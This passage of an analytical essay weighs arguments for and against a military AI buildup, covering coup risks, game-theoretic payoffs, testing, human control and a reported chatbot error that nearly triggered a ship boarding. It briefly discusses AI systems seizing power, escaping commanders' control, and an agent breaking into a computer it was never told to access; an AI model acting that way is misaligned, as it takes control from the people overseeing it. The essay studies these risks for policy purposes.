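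Secrecy makes a coup easier. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), governments know too little about the AI that companies use internally, which would let a small group prepare quickly and unseen. A race encourages more secrecy because developers want to stop rivals from copying them. Combining the work in one national project would give the government a clearer view of it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this could make a later halt easier, since fewer developers would have to agree. But it would probably alarm other countries, and it would put the most powerful systems under a single authority, which people worried about coups want to avoid.

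Advocates of racing reply that a rival's victory would threaten democracy more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest single risk of the technology. Aschenbrenner likewise feared a lasting dictatorship, and hoped American constitutional traditions would restrain the winner if the United States came first. The reply has force because China's ruling party already governs without free elections or independent courts, and its victory would almost certainly extend that system, while free elections and independent courts might survive an American victory. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

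The reply, then, shows that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one, but it is weaker as a reason to race, because racing lowers the chance that a victorious United States would stay democratic. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a safe system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system and deciding publicly what it should refuse would take time and openness, and a race leaves less of both. They also doubt that any institution could restrain superintelligence, but this is the least certain part of their case, since nobody has yet tried to build such institutions. The reply also leaves out a third possibility, that neither country builds the technology for now. If that is achievable, preferring an American victory to a Chinese one does not justify the race.

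Authoritarian governments face this danger too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the existing political or military authorities. A Chinese leader would have reason to fear a general or a project director with that power. But the leader might also want the system to protect his own position, so it is hard to say whether this fear would make him more cautious.

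### Denying the premises

The external critique covers existing weapons as well as superintelligence. In about 2023, an essay in Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, criticised Western technology companies that said they were building military AI to defend democracy. According to the essay, their case assumes that AI will decide wars between powers of similar strength, that it will make war more ethical, and that its dangers to democracy are easy to contain.

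Part of the essay's evidence on the first assumption is out of date. When it was written, militaries had not widely adopted machine learning for fighting, but they use it much more today. The essay also criticized companies for claiming that AI was giving Ukraine an edge without publishing figures to prove it. Wider use does not settle whether AI gives an army an edge, because an army can use a tool widely without it deciding the outcome of a war.

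The essay also rejected the American commission's warning about going without AI against opponents that act at machine speed. An army can cut the communications that an enemy's AI relies on, try camouflage that fools its cameras or use tactics missing from its training data. Russia's best defence against Ukrainian drones was radio jamming, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine now have drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Such drones depend less on the radio link that jamming cuts. Simple countermeasures can therefore make AI less decisive for a while, but they also give the other side a reason to make its weapons more autonomous.

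On ethics, advocates say that software does not get tired or angry or seek revenge. Just Security's essay replies that predictable AI is less useful in battle. A system that needs a person's approval before each step loses its speed, and a pilot has less control over ten autonomous drones than over one. Against a strong opponent, militaries would probably use thousands of drones, along with huge numbers of bombs and missiles. A warship's missile defence can be both fast and fairly predictable because its task is narrow, but the trade-off between predictability and usefulness becomes serious when an army uses AI for open-ended tasks. It affects safety as well as ethics, since an unpredictable weapon may start a fight that its owner did not want.

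The third assumption concerns democracy, and the essay's argument here does not depend on superintelligence. The United States was the first country to use military drones extensively. Others later used them in atrocities, and drones became a tool of surveillance and intimidation in more than one democracy. AI has a wider range of such uses. Controlling them requires slow testing and public debate, which advocates of a buildup say puts democracies behind their rivals. The essay accepts that this is probably true, but argues that a democracy that drops these procedures to win gives up part of what it is defending. Hegseth's board for waiving internal requirements is a later example of this choice.

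Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing in Lawfare, object to the idea of a race itself, because a race has a finish line and military AI has none. The space race arguably had one, the first landing on the Moon. In military AI, a state that gets ahead this year must do so again next year. To make a victory last, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do research or threaten it with annihilation. They want politicians who have such measures in mind to say so openly.

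They also argue that a leader's advances in AI spread to its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which showed that a model could do much better by working through a problem before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with the same ability. Companies also train their models on the answers of rivals' better models, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that develops AI faster may therefore help its rivals develop it faster too.

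Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing tiny circuits. Both depend on costly factories and practical skill. The second example weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because manufacturers use that method to make the most advanced AI chips. AI therefore depends partly on one of the technologies that are hardest to copy. A short lead can also be valuable if a war happens while it lasts.

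The strongest objection to their view is that AI self-improvement, which Aschenbrenner predicted, could turn a small lead into a huge one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns because of limits on hardware and electricity. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think AI's large role in writing AI software may be an early stage of self-improvement. If they are right, the external critique weakens but the internal one strengthens. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, very fast self-improvement also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

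Neither critique deals well with the possibility that an advantage in AI is large enough to win a limited war, over Taiwan for example, but too small to threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. A government would still have good reason to want such an advantage, and a rival would have little reason to bomb data centres to prevent it. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as so important that the government stops weighing the downsides of the AI it builds.

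## The case for a limited buildup

Some people accept parts of both the case for building up and the case against racing. They think a state should adopt AI where it strengthens defence, and hold back where it could escape commanders' control or weaken nuclear deterrence. For example, they would let software shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, but not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Most military uses of AI fall between those two, so the position depends on a good way to sort them.

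### The military advice in "Superintelligence Strategy"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, at the time. The paper is best known for proposing that states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. It also advises states to secure their supply of drones, bring AI carefully into military command, use it in cyber operations and keep people in charge of key decisions.

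The advice on drones carries the least risk. Chinese companies make many of the small drones and parts that other countries buy, so a country at war with China could lose its supplier when it needed replacements. Building factories outside China removes that weakness without making any weapon more autonomous, though a rival may still worry about the rising output.

Using AI in command is riskier because a software mistake can end up in an order, and human oversight is meant to catch such mistakes. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, stresses that the paper asks for "meaningful" human control, since people who have formal control but can't exercise it have lost it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this happens under real conditions, where people tend to trust the machine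 and have little time, so supervision turns into rubber-stamping. For example, an officer who must approve 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each.

It is also hard to say in advance which decisions are key. The decision to use a nuclear weapon obviously is, but a war could start from a small decision that nobody thought an officer needed to approve, such as how closely a drone boat follows a foreign warship.

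### Fast adoption with full testing

Paul Scharre bases his version of the middle position on how slowly militaries adopt new technology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposed a gap of six to twelve months between the leading American and Chinese laboratories. He estimated that the AI the US military uses is at least five years behind the frontier, and perhaps ten. If so, a lead of a few months between companies makes no difference in battle, and the advantage goes to the military that works out how to use the technology, as happened with tanks and aircraft. These are rough estimates from October 2025. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, a company's lead will matter more than Scharre thought.

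Scharre also wants the Pentagon to move faster. His *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, March 2026) praises the Pentagon's new strategy for focusing on speed. He blames past delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, and says it is a fallacy to blame ethics policies.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that the main danger is that militaries will skimp on testing. It gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

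A slow bureaucracy does not protect against this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Militaries also tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members.

Testing can also speed up adoption, because soldiers stop using weapons they don't trust. After the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon should take more risks with suppliers, by backing small firms and dropping failures quickly, but should modernise testing and oversight instead of cutting them.

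### Limits instead of a ban

Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, since no major military power supports one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also made it harder to ask a country under attack to give up weapons that might help it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* is more hopeful, citing the 1972 convention against biological weapons as evidence that fear of a technology can produce a global norm. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

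Scharre would explore a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people. Militaries have a good case for autonomy when they attack radars while jamming blocks their communications, but a weaker one when they target individuals. A soldier can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out and running away, but "You can't stop being a person." Scharre admits, however, that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want autonomous weapons that target people too.

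He also suggests an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He intends it for tense periods in peacetime and does not expect such rules to hold in a war.

A state can adopt other limits on its own. US policy is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Scharre says it is unclear what that means in practice. He wants the military to define which uses of AI it allows, in secret if necessary. Nuclear warning already relies on two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. For the riskiest uses of AI, he suggests similarly having a second algorithm, trained on different data, check the first.

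Scharre's idea of "human circuit breakers" comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too fast. An autonomous system would have built-in bounds, and a person would have to act before it could continue past them. For example, a group of drones might fire at five targets and then have to wait for permission. Two cyberweapons show what such bounds can achieve. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but Scharre credits its safeguards with preventing collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage in 2017.

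Scharre recognises that militaries cannot fully copy stock exchanges, because an exchange can stop every trader at once and nobody can stop both sides in a war. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes automated warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk, but such a system pauses only one side's weapons, and the enemy can keep shooting. Circuit breakers are therefore most useful against accidents and in crises, when neither side wants to fight, and commanders will be tempted to loosen them once fighting starts.

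### Drexler on uncertainty

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a broader reason for limits in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), arguing that no government can be confident of winning. New algorithms keep changing how much computing power a given result requires, and AI that helps with AI research makes sudden advances more likely. Governments also don't know what their rivals have stolen. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Even a state with better systems can't be sure they will work against an enemy that adapts.

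Removing the uncertainty about which side will win could be worse, because the side that expected to lose might take desperate measures, as in the Manhattan trap.

Drexler is more confident about the long run. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to design and build complex systems quickly and in huge numbers. States could then deploy enough defences to make attacking pointless, and could check each other's weapons without exposing every secret. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) calls reversing current policy unrealistic and proposes a late "pivot". Governments would keep competing for now, but prepare detailed plans for switching to defence together when the risks become impossible to ignore.

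Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, sets out the choice as a game with illustrative payoffs:

| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | +95 for each | A: −100, B: +100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A: +100, B: −100 | Anything from −100 to +100 for each |

He says that informed, rational states that were confident in each other would cooperate. But on these numbers, seeking dominance gives a state a better result whatever the other side does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A gets an average of 0 at even odds by doing the same and a certain −100 by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so confidence alone is not enough to make the states cooperate.

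Detecting cheating would change the result. Suppose that whenever B notices A cheating in time, both return to an even contest worth 0 on average. With a 10 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 90 to A, less than the 95 from cooperating. Any chance above 5 percent makes cooperating the better choice. The threshold is this low only because 95 is so close to 100. Drexler chose such close values because he believes AI will create so much wealth that a larger share adds little. He concedes that the numbers may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil", which matters a great deal if the dispute is over Taiwan.

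Uncertainty can also lead a government to build more, as insurance against what its rival might have, and Kreps considers uncertainty itself the main danger. Drexler shows that betting everything on victory is reckless, but a state could accept this and still arm heavily.

### What a limited buildup assumes

A limited buildup requires states to tell defensive uses of AI from destabilising ones. This is hardest in cyber operations. AI that finds software flaws lets defenders fix them, but Scharre notes that finding a flaw and finding its patch are much the same task, so an attacker can use the same tool. Kreps and colleagues propose an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications, but states would still have to work out which military applications are safe.

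A defensive system can also be destabilising. If one state could shoot down nearly all of a rival's missiles, the rival could no longer rely on its ability to retaliate. This is a problem for Drexler's plan unless both sides deploy their defences together. Scharre's limits largely avoid this problem because they govern what a weapon may do, such as whether it may target people, regardless of whether the technology behind it is defensive.

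The limits must also survive competition. Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre has no good answer to how anyone could limit the speed of war. The V-22's developers cut their tests to meet a schedule even without pressure from an enemy, which would have given them more reason to hurry. Limits that exist only as internal policy are easy to drop. The Pentagon ordered a new framework for testing AI in May 2021, but less than five years later Hegseth listed testing among the obstacles to speed.

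Rivals must also read restraint correctly, although they can't see the tests a military runs or the limits in its software. Scharre recommends signals that cost something, such as spending on test facilities. He also wants officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because such talk may encourage others to cut corners. But a rival could mistake restraint for weakness, and Scharre worries that China's leaders see the United States as a declining power unwilling to fight a long war. A rival could also take restraint for a trick, much as Beijing took Amodei's proposal to slow down for an attempt to contain China.

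There is some evidence that Chinese officers also want limits. Those Scharre has spoken to distrust AI and want people to supervise it. But he still fears that China's military would take more risks with testing because it feels behind. Private conversations are also weak evidence of how an army would behave under pressure.

### Too slow, or a race under another name?

Advocates of superiority object that a limited buildup is too slow. But by Scharre's estimates, six months of testing makes the delay only a tenth longer for a military five years behind the frontier, and cutting bureaucracy could save far more time. This reply is less convincing for a military that updates its software every month, because its software would be outdated before a six-month test ended. Such a military would need continuous testing, with a full review only for major changes. The objection is strongest during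 a war, when an army may reasonably prefer a faulty drone now to a reliable one next year.

Critics of an AI arms race argue that a limited buildup is still an arms race. Drexler partly supports them when he writes that his late pivot is compatible with arms racing in the near and medium term, and that under deep uncertainty, deterrence "becomes indistinguishable from pursuit of offensive superiority". A state planning to pivot would therefore look much the same to a rival as one planning to dominate. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that keeping people in control gets harder as autonomous weapons spread and governments commit to buying them.

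Drexler replies that competition builds the factories and skills that a later defensive effort would need. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that military strength can help push a reluctant rival towards an arrangement that benefits both. That may be true, but he is asking governments to change course late, when the leader has the most to give up. Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety has the same weakness.

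Scharre has a better answer to this complaint, because a state can adopt several of his limits now, sacrificing time, money or military advantage to do so. A state racing at full speed would not delay a weapon until it passes its tests, or give up weapons that hunt people. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum follows his advice on speed much more closely than his advice on testing.

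## The premises stated one by one

People who argue for a military AI buildup usually go straight from the threat to the remedy: a rival is building, so the state must build faster. The conclusion follows only if several other claims are true as well:

1. Rivals will gain dangerous military AI whatever the state does.
2. Commanders can control the state's AI systems, and can correct or stop them when they go wrong.
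3. The state can win a technical lead, keep it and turn it into military advantage.
4. The race will not provoke a war or undermine nuclear deterrence.
5. The state's allies and suppliers will stay reliable.
6. No agreement that both sides could check would serve the state better.

Each premise needs different evidence. Accident records and tests, for example, are evidence about control, but not about whether a rival would sign a treaty.

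The claims about rivals and agreements concern different situations. A rival might keep building if the state held back alone, yet stop if both stopped together and each could check the other. Showing that one-sided restraint would fail therefore doesn't show that an agreement would fail.

The premise about war is too strict if taken literally, because almost any buildup adds some risk of war. A sensible advocate claims only that building up removes more risk than it adds.

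Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the argument differently. They find four assumptions behind a race to AGI, namely that someone can build it soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive advantage, that a state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or is likely to. Control appears only in the second assumption, so a reader can overlook that they are also assuming a state could control AGI.

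*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines a narrower argument, that a country should drop safety rules to win. This argument also assumes a lasting lead and a net gain in security, but it adds the premise that safety rules slow developers down a great deal. That premise is not among the six because a state could build up fast and keep its rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. But he notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to weapons testing.

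### What each argument needs

The parity, superiority and decisive-advantage arguments depend on these premises to different degrees. The ratings here are judgements about the logic of each argument, not about whether the premises are true.

| Premise | Parity | Superiority | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals build anyway | Strong: without a threat there is nothing to match | Moderate: a lead in AI could also deter a rival that has none | Strong: without a competitor there is no hurry |
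| Commanders keep control | Moderate: a narrow defensive system can fail without ruining the state | Strong: fast adoption puts AI into strikes and command | Essential: a superintelligence out of control could destroy its builder |
| A lead can be won, kept and used | Weak: the state only has to avoid falling far behind | Essential: the lead is the whole aim | Essential: the lead may be short, but it must overcome nuclear deterrence |
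| No war, and deterrence holds | Moderate: matching a rival is less alarming than passing it, but fast weapons can still start a war by accident | Strong: a rival may fear for its nuclear forces | Essential until the state wins: the rival must not attack first |
| Allies and suppliers stay reliable | Moderate: simpler systems can have several suppliers | Strong: a lasting lead needs lasting supplies | Strong until the state wins: the project needs huge numbers of advanced chips |
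| No better agreement exists | Moderate: limits on both sides could close the gap, but would not stop criminals | Strong: equal limits would end the lead | Strong: a mutual halt would remove the danger of coming second |

The parity argument is the easiest to defend. It still depends on part of the premise about a lead, that AI gives armies a real advantage, because otherwise a rival would have no gap to exploit. It also tends to justify more than parity, because a government that can't tell how good its rival's software is may build a margin of safety. The larger that margin, the more the government relies on the premises of the superiority argument.

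The decisive-advantage argument depends on the most premises, partly because it claims the greatest benefit from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, losing the race is much less terrible, because the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may catch up. An advocate who drops the claim of decisive advantage has less to prove, but also loses the main reason for accepting extreme risks.

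Two of the premises also conflict in this version, because a lead that could defeat a rival's nuclear forces would by definition undermine deterrence. An advocate can hope at most that the rival does not attack before the project succeeds, and the Manhattan trap argument gives reason to doubt that.

### Four theses about decisive advantage

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz states the four claims behind the decisive-advantage argument as separate theses:

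- **Theoretical thesis:** it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive advantage.
- **Beneficial hegemony thesis:** other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with that advantage.
- **Practical thesis:** the United States can build such AI under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- **Race thesis:** trying to build it is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if other countries react against the attempt.

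The theoretical thesis concerns only what is possible. Someone can accept it and still think that no country should have so much power, or that the technology is a century away. Someone can also accept the hegemony thesis without the practical one, because they may want an American victory but doubt that it is achievable.

The practical thesis is demanding because a country much stronger than its opponent often still can't impose its will. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all of which he counts as failures. Iraq is a less clear case than he suggests, since the United States did remove the government it attacked. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have only stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact with outsiders. This is a weak comparison, as he partly admits, because no modern state has much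 to gain from conquering the island. Still, both examples show that a country can have a huge technical advantage and be unwilling to accept the deaths and suffering that using it would cause.

Accepting the practical thesis does not settle whether to race either, because a plan that would succeed if other states did not respond may fail when they do. The Soviet Union built its own nuclear weapons after the Manhattan Project, and China might likewise respond to an American AI project with one of its own.

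The race thesis also compares racing with the other policies open to the United States, so finishing ahead of China would not be enough to prove it.

Mateusz, writing in spring 2025, thought the practical thesis was probably false, and asked what would happen if the United States acted on it anyway. Research might stall after producing some useful inventions. Or both countries might progress steadily without either getting far enough ahead to dominate. They might then end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could escalate.

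The United States might also gain a large lead that fell short of a decisive advantage, and would then have to decide what to do before China caught up. Mateusz doubts that it would attack, since it did not strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. He concludes that a race is pointless if the government is unwilling to use its lead. This goes too far, because a lead can deter an invasion without an attack. But that kind of lead is the goal in the superiority argument, and a state can seek it without trying to dominate the world.

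Someone can reject the practical thesis and still consider AI unsafe. Mateusz notes that an AI system might destabilise civilisation, or take it over, yet be unable to reliably deliver victory to the country that built it.

### How the premises combine

An argument that needs several premises can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. For example, if four premises are each 80 percent likely and independent, meaning that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. With six such premises, it is about 26 percent.

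The premises behind a buildup are correlated. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could end deterrence and cut off a vital supplier at the same time. Premises that tend to fail together are also more likely than independent ones to all be true. In the extreme case, where four premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true and are always either all true or all false, the chance that all four are true is 80 percent.

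Dependence between premises can also lower the chance that they all hold. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that one state will get ahead, and that deterrence is certain to hold if none does but has only a 75 percent chance of holding if one does. The premises that a state will get ahead and that deterrence will hold are then each 80 percent likely, but the chance that both are true is only 60 percent, compared with 64 percent if they were independent. With four premises that are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 80 percent, if they always fail together.

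Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example of how one danger may be more likely if another is less likely. If AI systems are unlikely to seize power for themselves, catastrophic misuse, such as a coup, may be more likely. One reason is that a system that reliably obeys its operators will also obey bad ones.

The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. If one premise is split into winning a lead, keeping it and using it, and each step is given an 80 percent chance, multiplying them gives the premise a 51 percent chance. A critic could make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. It is fairer to estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded, which often gives a higher figure than judging the step alone.

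Even if the 41 percent figure were correct, it would not be the chance that a buildup is wise, which also depends on how much harm would follow if a premise were false. Some premises can fail by a little, as when a supplier delivers late. A state that can't keep its lead may still have parity, and that may be enough to deter an attack. A policy with a false premise can also be better than the alternatives. But if the premise about control is false and the system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the buildup could be disastrous even if the other five premises are true.

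### When building is worth the risk

A second illustration adds costs. Suppose that a state loses 15 if it holds back while a rival builds, and loses nothing if both hold back. Building costs it 1, or 60 in total if building causes a disaster. Let *q* be the probability that the rival builds even if the state holds back, and *d* the added risk of disaster that comes from building. The expected results are:

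- Holding back: −15*q*
- Building: −1 × (1 − *d*) − 60 × *d*, which simplifies to −1 − 59*d*

Building is better when −1 − 59*d* > −15*q*. Rearranging this gives *d* < (15*q* − 1) / 59.

If the rival is 80 percent likely to build anyway, building is better as long as the added risk of disaster stays below 11 / 59, or about 19 percent. If the rival is 30 percent likely to build, the limit is 3.5 / 59, or about 6 percent. Two officials who both put the added risk at 10 percent would therefore give opposite advice if one thought the rival 80 percent likely to build and the other 30 percent. If the rival were less than about 7 percent likely to build, holding back would be better even if building carried no risk of disaster.

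All six premises affect this calculation. The premise about rivals sets *q*, which a checkable agreement would lower. Failures of control and deterrence raise *d*, and unreliable suppliers make building more expensive. The premise about a lead is implicit in the assumption that building saves the state the whole loss of 15. If building saved only half of that loss, the limit at a probability of 0.8 would fall from 19 percent to about 9 percent.

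It is easy to overestimate *q*. It describes what the rival would do if the state held back, but observers today see only what the rival does while the state is building. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, the rival's current programme is partly a response to the state's own, so it is poor evidence of what the rival would do if the state held back.

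A similar mistake can make *d* too high. If a rival is going to build anyway, its systems may cause a disaster whatever the state does, so *d* should include only the risk that the state's own programme adds. This is the best reply to people who cite the total danger of AI as a reason for one country to stop. The reply is weaker if the state's programme makes the rival hurry, because the state then also adds to the risk from the rival's systems.

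The result also depends on how much worse a disaster is than falling behind. The two are equally bad in Katzke and Futerman's example of a government that would choose to build, but here a disaster is four times as bad as falling behind. If a disaster's harm were 600 instead of 60, for instance because it might kill most of humanity, the limit at a probability of 0.8 would be less than 2 percent.

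Real governments do not have exact values for the formula, and Drexler thinks they cannot even tell how their uncertainty will change as AI improves. With an added risk of 10 percent, building and holding back come out equal when *q* is about 0.46, so a government that knows only that *q* is between 0.3 and 0.8 cannot use the calculation to choose between them. It may learn more by finding out how the rival would respond to a small act of restraint than by refining its other estimates. The formula also leaves out a limited buildup, which could avoid much of the loss of 15 with a lower risk of disaster.

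### What the case for restraint assumes

Advocates of restraint rely on premises too, and the same tests apply to them:

1. Rivals are less likely to build, or will build more slowly, if the state holds back.
2. Each side would rather have mutual restraint than win the race.
3. Each side can check the other well enough to trust it, without giving away too many secrets.
4. A state that finds its rival cheating can recover before the rival's lead becomes dangerous.
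5. No third party builds the technology instead.
6. Governments and researchers use the extra time to reduce the dangers.

Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the premises behind a buildup has to do the same for the premises behind restraint. If there are six independent premises, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26 percent. Restraint can also make states safer when some of its premises are false. If a third party builds a weaker system, the two main rivals may still be safer for having held back.

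The preference for mutual restraint distinguishes a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that make a race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma, then change them in three steps. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
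| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously. Before the last step in the table, a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Holding back becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only when the last step raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation is feasible and makes both sides safer. Advocates of a buildup deny that assumption when they say that no checkable agreement would serve the state better.

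If cooperation is as valuable as the last row implies, a state can hold back without trusting its rival completely. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 5*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one in three. Katzke and Futerman use a wider gap, with 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, the threshold falls to one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors missed a good deal. But this argument holds only for governments that see the dangers as they do. A government that still believes the first row of the table would race however good the inspections were, unless it expected to be punished for cheating.

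The premise about third parties gets harder to satisfy as the technology spreads. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 percent. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of those could have afforded a frontier project, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to allow superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore work for some years and then need many more members.

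These premises are also easier to defend for some kinds of AI than for others. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement covering AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses look nearly the same and it will be used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspections close enough to find a breach would also reveal much that a state wants to hide. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence, since such a project would be hard to hide and no economy depends on it yet. If they are right, restraint is more practical for the kind of AI that worries advocates of decisive advantage than for the drones and cyber tools behind the parity argument.

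## Whether the systems can be controlled

The premise that commanders can control their AI systems combines three claims: that the system is accurate enough for its job, that people catch its errors in time, and that it stays within its orders. Each can be true without the others. A chatbot that follows its instructions may misread a shipping document, for example, and an agent that rarely makes mistakes may still break into a computer it was never told to access. Most public evidence about military systems concerns accuracy and whether people catch errors. Evidence on whether AI stays within its orders comes mainly from the companies that build it.

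### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot. CNN reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

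The error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews, the analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. All four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship. In Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

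Checks failed at four points. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. The second use of AI then made that answer look like finished intelligence. Nobody stopped the report before it circulated, and the commanders who received it treated it as accurate and began an operation. The late review was the only check that worked.

If officers must re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, that review means the safeguards worked, though later than anyone would like, but if it took place only because one officer got suspicious, the United States was lucky. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that there is no public information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

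One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about what China would have done, and a boarding might have led only to an angry diplomatic protest. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how bad the mistake was. Some industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses and could have misled a person too.

The episode would matter less if it were a freak event, but one source said that similar errors had occurred before. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent standards, with no single set of rules for checking AI output before an operation relies on it. Veteran intelligence officials added that the tools increase the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust them too readily. The scale is large as well. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million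 people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If only one prompt in a million put a false claim into an official report, that would still mean dozens of false claims. (It is not known whether the analyst used GenAI.mil, another government tool or a commercial chatbot.)

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People trusted military software too much long before chatbots existed. The best-investigated case is the Patriot air defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. An American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a Patriot radar locking on to him then fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

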